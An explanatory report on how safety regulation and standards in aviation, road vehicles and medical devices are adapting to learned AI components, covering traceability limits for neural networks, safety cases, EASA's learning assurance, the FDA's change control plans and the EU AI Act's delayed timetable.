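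Suppose an aircraft's software must apply the brakes if the aircraft is on the ground and an obstacle is less than four seconds away. Engineers record links in both directions between this requirement and the code that meets it. They use such links to find requirements that have not been implemented, and code that no requirement calls for and that may do something nobody intended.

The engineers then write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests run. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also take every decision both ways, and at level A they must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough for the brake:

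| On the ground | Obstacle under four seconds away | Brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | On |
| Yes | No | Off |
| No | Yes | Off |

A decision with ten conditions may need as few as 11 tests, although the conditions can combine in 1,024 ways. If some code never runs during testing, the engineers have missed a test or a requirement, or the code shouldn't be there.

Before changing the software, engineers work out which requirements, code and tests the change affects. Raising the threshold from four seconds to five affects one rule and its tests, so most of the earlier evidence remains valid.

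### The same checks on a neural network

A neural network's code can pass these checks easily. It is a fairly short program that multiplies the input by stored numbers, adds up the results, and repeats this for each layer. Engineers can trace every line to a requirement for the arithmetic, and processing a single photograph may run every statement.

If someone replaced all the learned numbers in SMIRK, the experimental emergency brake, with random ones, the network could no longer recognise a pedestrian. The code would be the same, and so would the tracing and statement coverage, so only tests on images would reveal the difference. Those tests show how the network performs on a sample, which is much weaker evidence than a test of each condition in a written rule.

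DO-178C covers files of numbers that a program loads, and engineers must check that the values are correct. They can check an aircraft's maximum weight against a document, but no document gives the right value for any of the numbers in a pedestrian detector.

Change control has the same problem. Retraining can alter every parameter in the network, so engineers can't identify a part that is unaffected. When Bennaceur and colleagues retrained their detector to recognise children, for example, inspecting its code could not show that it still recognised adults as well as before. They would have to repeat all the tests, ideally on new images.

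The old checks are still worth doing because a network's code can contain ordinary programming mistakes, but they don't cover its learned behaviour. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, the European aviation regulator EASA (2026) acknowledges that engineers may be unable to describe this behaviour fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones.

### What researchers had proposed by 2022

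Silva Neto and colleagues found that research on assuring the safety of AI had grown quickly from 2016 and followed five main approaches. Researchers tested the system from outside, confined it within a safety envelope, designed it to fail safely, examined its internals with explanation methods, or controlled the whole development process. The reviewers proposed 15 themes for further work, including analysing datasets for safety and justifying the settings developers choose before training.

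None of the five approaches can replace DO-178C on its own. For instance, a safety envelope requires engineers to know where the safe limits are, and a careful process doesn't guarantee a good model. Silva Neto and colleagues described partial methods, and in 2022 a manufacturer had no accepted way to combine them into an application for approval.

Tambon and colleagues found few direct proposals for certification. One early idea was to restrict the network enough for older methods to work. Kurd and Kelly, for example, designed engine-control networks with learned rules that people could read and outputs that stayed within set limits. This is practical for a controller with a few inputs but not for a network that processes million-pixel camera images.

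### Safety cases

A safety case offers more freedom than a fixed list of checks, because the manufacturer chooses the evidence and has to argue that it is sufficient. Many follow a structure of claims, arguments and evidence. A small part of a case for SMIRK could read:

Claim: In its operational design domain, the detector misses pedestrians within 50 metres in at most 7% of images.

The argument is that the miss rate in the test is a fair estimate of the miss rate in use, because the test images cover the distances, walking speeds and partly hidden people found in that domain, and the developers did not train on those images.

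Evidence: In independent testing, the detector missed pedestrians in 3.2% of images.

A critical reader would accept the test score but question the argument. Both the test and the domain are simulated, so the case doesn't support claims about real roads unless the developers add evidence that real images resemble the simulated ones. Writing out the argument exposes this assumption, which readers could miss if they saw only the test score.

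A safety case can also make people wrongly confident that a system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the fire hazard, partly because they assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A regulator therefore needs staff who can challenge the argument in a safety case, not just confirm that the document exists.

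Safety cases for AI are still immature. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies found by August 2025 and identified three common weaknesses. Many cases claim that a system is no worse than some baseline without showing that the baseline is safe. Many don't state how recent, independent or complete their evidence is. At most 10% of the studies connect the claims to monitoring after release, so in the rest, nothing in the case would prompt a review if the system's performance declined.

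Lee and colleagues propose templates to correct these faults. One limits the claim to a tested set of conditions, and outside those conditions the system must stop, reduce its functions or hand over to a person. In another, the developer must list the changes that would require a new assessment. This matters for products built on another company's language model, because that company may update the model without telling the manufacturer. The templates have had little testing. The team focuses mainly on generative AI, and their case study is a government tool for evaluating tenders, where a failure is unlikely to cause deaths.

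### Aviation: EASA's levels and learning assurance

EASA classifies AI by how much authority it has.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Do not interact with it directly |
| 1A | Adds to what a person can perceive or understand | Make every decision and carry it out |
| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision or action | Make every decision and carry it out |
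| 2A and 2B | Can choose and carry out actions, in cooperation (2A) or closer collaboration (2B) | Oversee it and can override it at any time |
| 3A | Decides and acts | Safeguard it from a distance |
| 3B | Decides and acts | Take no part |

These levels do not indicate how severe a failure would be. A Level 1 system that only advises a pilot could still contribute to a crash. In Issue 2 of its Concept Paper (2024), EASA therefore also limits how critical a learned component may be. It will at first accept no components trained on labelled data at the two highest assurance levels, A and B, and it will accept those trained on unlabelled data only at level D. The agency cites limited operating experience and the lack of agreed ways to meet some of the hardest objectives.

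For permitted uses, EASA proposes learning assurance. This is planned work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the component performs well enough on new data. Developers define the operating conditions, show that their data represent those conditions, and train and verify the model. They then install it on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again, because converting it to run on a smaller processor can change its outputs. The resulting evidence links operating conditions to data and data to measured performance, replacing the link from requirements to code that learned components lack.

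Issue 2 is guidance, not law, but EASA has already applied its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. These are requirements for a particular product where the ordinary rules don't fit.

In November 2025 EASA took a step toward a binding framework by publishing a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to EASA, these respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They would also prohibit safety-related systems from learning while in service. Developers would have to retrain them offline and introduce each update through a documented process, as EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. This would remove one of the hardest certification problems, a product that changes after approval, but an unchanged model can still become outdated.

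The proposal is not yet in force. AVweb reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal, adapting the general framework to each area of aviation, was due in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). EASA's September 2026 summary of its AI work did not list it among the published documents.

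In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 3 and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from stated knowledge) and Level 3 systems. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, describes a further proposal called net safety benefit. If an AI system clearly made flying safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one step, but never for the most catastrophic failures. This would give manufacturers credit for preventing accidents, which certification has traditionally not done. It could also weaken the checks on a system because of a benefit that is very hard to measure when accidents are so rare.

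### The missing aviation standard and the FAA

Manufacturers also need an agreed method for meeting EASA's objectives, like the one DO-178C provides for ordinary software. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, the European aviation standards body, has been working on one since 2019. The method is called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe.

The committee opened a draft for public comment in August 2025, as announced in EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by SAE International and EUROCAE, gave June 2026 as the publication target at that time. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Its supporting information, worked use cases and analysis of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027. A company applying for certification now therefore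 has to agree directly with the regulator on much of its method.

In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA prefers to work within existing aviation rules, start with less critical uses, and rely on industry standards where they exist. It also distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which keeps changing. Like EASA, the FAA is cautious, but it has not proposed a comparable general framework. It can approve a fixed component project by project, which is flexible but gives the next applicant less guidance.

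### Road vehicles

Car manufacturers have more published standards to work with. The table applies four of them to an automated car that might hit a pedestrian.

| Standard | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (second edition 2018) | Hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems | A fault stops the camera from sending images |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards from a system that works as built but isn't good enough for the situation, including foreseeable misuse | The camera works, but low sun hides the pedestrian |
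| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety of AI in road vehicles, including training data and the argument that the AI is safe | The training images contain too few children |
| UL 4600 (first edition 2020) | The safety case for a whole product that works without human supervision | The company must argue that the car, its maintenance and its remote support are safe together |

Many of the ISO 26262 methods that Salay and Czarnecki assessed fail without a full specification. ISO 21448 fills an important gap by covering dangers that arise when no part is broken, as is often the case when a vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian. Engineers following it look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour and try to reduce the number of undiscovered dangerous situations. But they can't count those situations, so they have to judge when they have searched enough.

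ISO/PAS 8800 addresses the learned component directly, and UL 4600 covers how to combine the evidence into an overall argument that the car is safe. Neither sets a maximum crash rate for automated cars. Two companies could follow the same standards and reach different levels of safety, which is one reason mileage and crash records are still necessary.

These standards are mostly voluntary, whereas UN vehicle regulations are binding in countries that apply them, including EU members and Japan. UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads. It originally limited them to 60 km/h but has allowed up to 130 km/h since January 2023. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car must start bringing itself to a safe stop, normally at least ten seconds after the request. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 assistance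 and requires the car to monitor whether the driver is paying attention.

Neither regulation was written for driverless taxis. The UN forum responsible for vehicle rules therefore drafted a broader regulation for automated driving and planned to vote on it in June 2026. The draft combines a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, tests on tracks and roads, and reports on vehicles in service. In the United States, by contrast, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but include no general test of how well an automated system drives.

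### Medicine: similarity and planned updates

Most AI medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer names an earlier, legally marketed device with the same intended use and shows that the new one is substantially equivalent. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety questions and that the new device is as safe and effective as the earlier one. A device with no suitable predecessor needs another route.

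Judging a new product by its equivalence to an existing one saves work when the existing product is well understood and the two differ little, but small differences can accumulate. If each new scan reader missed one more cancer in 100 than the device it was compared with, and reviewers accepted each as equivalent, the tenth successor would miss ten more cancers in 100 than the original. Equivalence also does not show that the original improved patients' health, and studies have linked missing clinical validation to later recalls.

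The FDA has made more progress on updates. Ordinarily, a manufacturer needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This discourages improvements to models that need regular retraining. In December 2022 Congress authorised predetermined change control plans, which let manufacturers get certain future changes approved in advance. The FDA published its final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024.

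A plan contains a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For a sepsis alarm, it might allow yearly retraining on data from recent patients. The protocol could require testing the new version on patients whose data was not used for training, and allow its release only if it caught at least as many cases as the old version with no more false alarms. If it failed, the hospital would keep the old version. Adding a new disease would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

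The regulator thus approves a procedure, not each resulting model. This is sensible if the protocol is strict and the test patients resemble those the device will serve. A weak protocol could let a worse model reach thousands of patients without another review. Similarly, under the EU AI Act, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment do not count as a substantial modification.

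### IEC 61508 and the EU AI Act

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and the car, railway and nuclear industries developed their own standards from it. Its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at the top three of four safety integrity levels. This advice covers only fault correction and predates modern neural networks, but engineers often treat it as a ban on AI.

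In 2024 ISO and IEC published a technical report, TR 5469, that sorts AI technology into three classes instead of simply discouraging its use. Engineers can assess the first and simplest class with existing safety standards. The second class requires extra methods to cover what those standards miss, and no known set of methods is enough for the third. A pedestrian detector would normally be in the second class at best. The report gives advice rather than requirements, so ISO and IEC began developing a technical specification, TS 22440, to follow it.

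The EU AI Act does set requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, but most of them are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new timetable is:

- **2 December 2027:** systems for listed uses, which include critical infrastructure and recruitment
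- **2 August 2028:** AI in products covered by certain EU product laws, or AI that is itself such a product

Medical devices are in the second group. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the dates are fixed, so they will apply even if the standards are late again.

Lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they write industry-specific rules for aircraft, cars and trains. The Omnibus moved machinery into this group and requires the European Commission to add matching safety requirements to machinery law by August 2028.

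The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software in a regulated product does not have a safety function if it only provides convenience or improves performance, but it can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. A route planner would probably fall outside the definition if its errors only wasted fuel, but should fall within it if they could cause an aircraft to crash.

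The treatment of existing products is the most contested part. If a manufacturer sells the first unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy scan software in 2035 that never had to comply with the Act, although medical device law would still apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption may also discourage manufacturers from making major improvements, because a significant redesign would bring the product under the new rules.

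### Which gaps have closed

Rules and standards have caught up with several of the reviews' criticisms, but few of these changes have much of a record in use.

| Gap | On paper in December 2026 | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| No full specification of learned behaviour | Partly closed by requirements for data and operating conditions | Partly closed, because nobody can list every condition in advance |
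| Harm without a malfunction | Closed for cars by ISO 21448 | Partly closed, because unknown situations remain |
| Approval of model updates | Closed for US medical devices | In use, with little evidence yet about effects on patients |
| No accepted method for learned aircraft components | Open until ED-324 appears and regulators accept it | Open, apart from individual projects |
| Weak monitoring after release | Partly closed by UL 4600 and, from 2027, the AI Act | Mostly open, because few safety cases include it and device regulators do not count uses |
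| No proof of extremely low failure rates | Open | Open |

The most serious gap is in failure rates, and better documentation can't close it. Learning assurance can make a failure less likely, but it doesn't show that a detector fails less than once in a billion hours. EASA acknowledges this limit by refusing to accept learned components at the top two assurance levels. Manufacturers can still use AI in functions at those levels if a conventional component prevents its errors from becoming catastrophic.

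The best example of progress is in how the rules handle model updates. When the earlier reviews appeared, a manufacturer had to choose between freezing a model and repeatedly seeking approval. US law now gives medical device makers an alternative, and EASA proposes a controlled process for aviation. It remains to be seen whether models updated this way perform better on later patients and flights.

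### Strict rules, or earlier benefits

Supporters of strict rules argue that regulators have the most power before a product goes on sale. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI on aircraft should meet the same standards as any other system, that opaque systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work, and that people should keep sole authority over decisions. Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model before independent researchers found how many cases it missed, which supports the general concern.

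Delays to the AI Act can also reward companies for releasing risky systems before the rules apply. Soares (2026) quotes the EU lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. He calls the exemption for existing products a loophole and warns that the riskiest systems have the most to gain from early release. Nobody has yet shown that companies are rushing out medical or industrial products because of this incentive.

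The opposing argument is that people are harmed while a useful product waits for approval. EASA notes that some AI applications reduce existing risks or allow improvements that conventional methods can't achieve. By Waymo's own benchmark, human drivers would have had about 840 more injury crashes than its cars over the same distance. A rule requiring proof of safety before any driverless service could start would have prevented Waymo from collecting that evidence, but it would also have kept Cruise's car off the road in San Francisco.

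Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only postponed the problem. A delay without simpler rules seems a poor compromise, because patients wait longer for protection and manufacturers still face the full burden later. But a requirement can be expensive and still be worth having, so the claim that the Act demands too much has to be argued separately for each requirement.

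The harm done by delaying approval depends on how dangerous the present situation is. About 1.2 million people a year die on the world's roads, so delaying a system that drives much better than people could lead to many avoidable deaths. Airliner accidents usually kill a few hundred people a year, so even a perfect AI system could prevent only a small number of deaths, while a fault shared across a fleet could kill hundreds. This supports a strict limit on learned components in flight controls and a faster route for driverless cars, provided that companies start with a small fleet, report their mileage and crashes, and lose their permission to operate if their safety record is worse than human drivers'.
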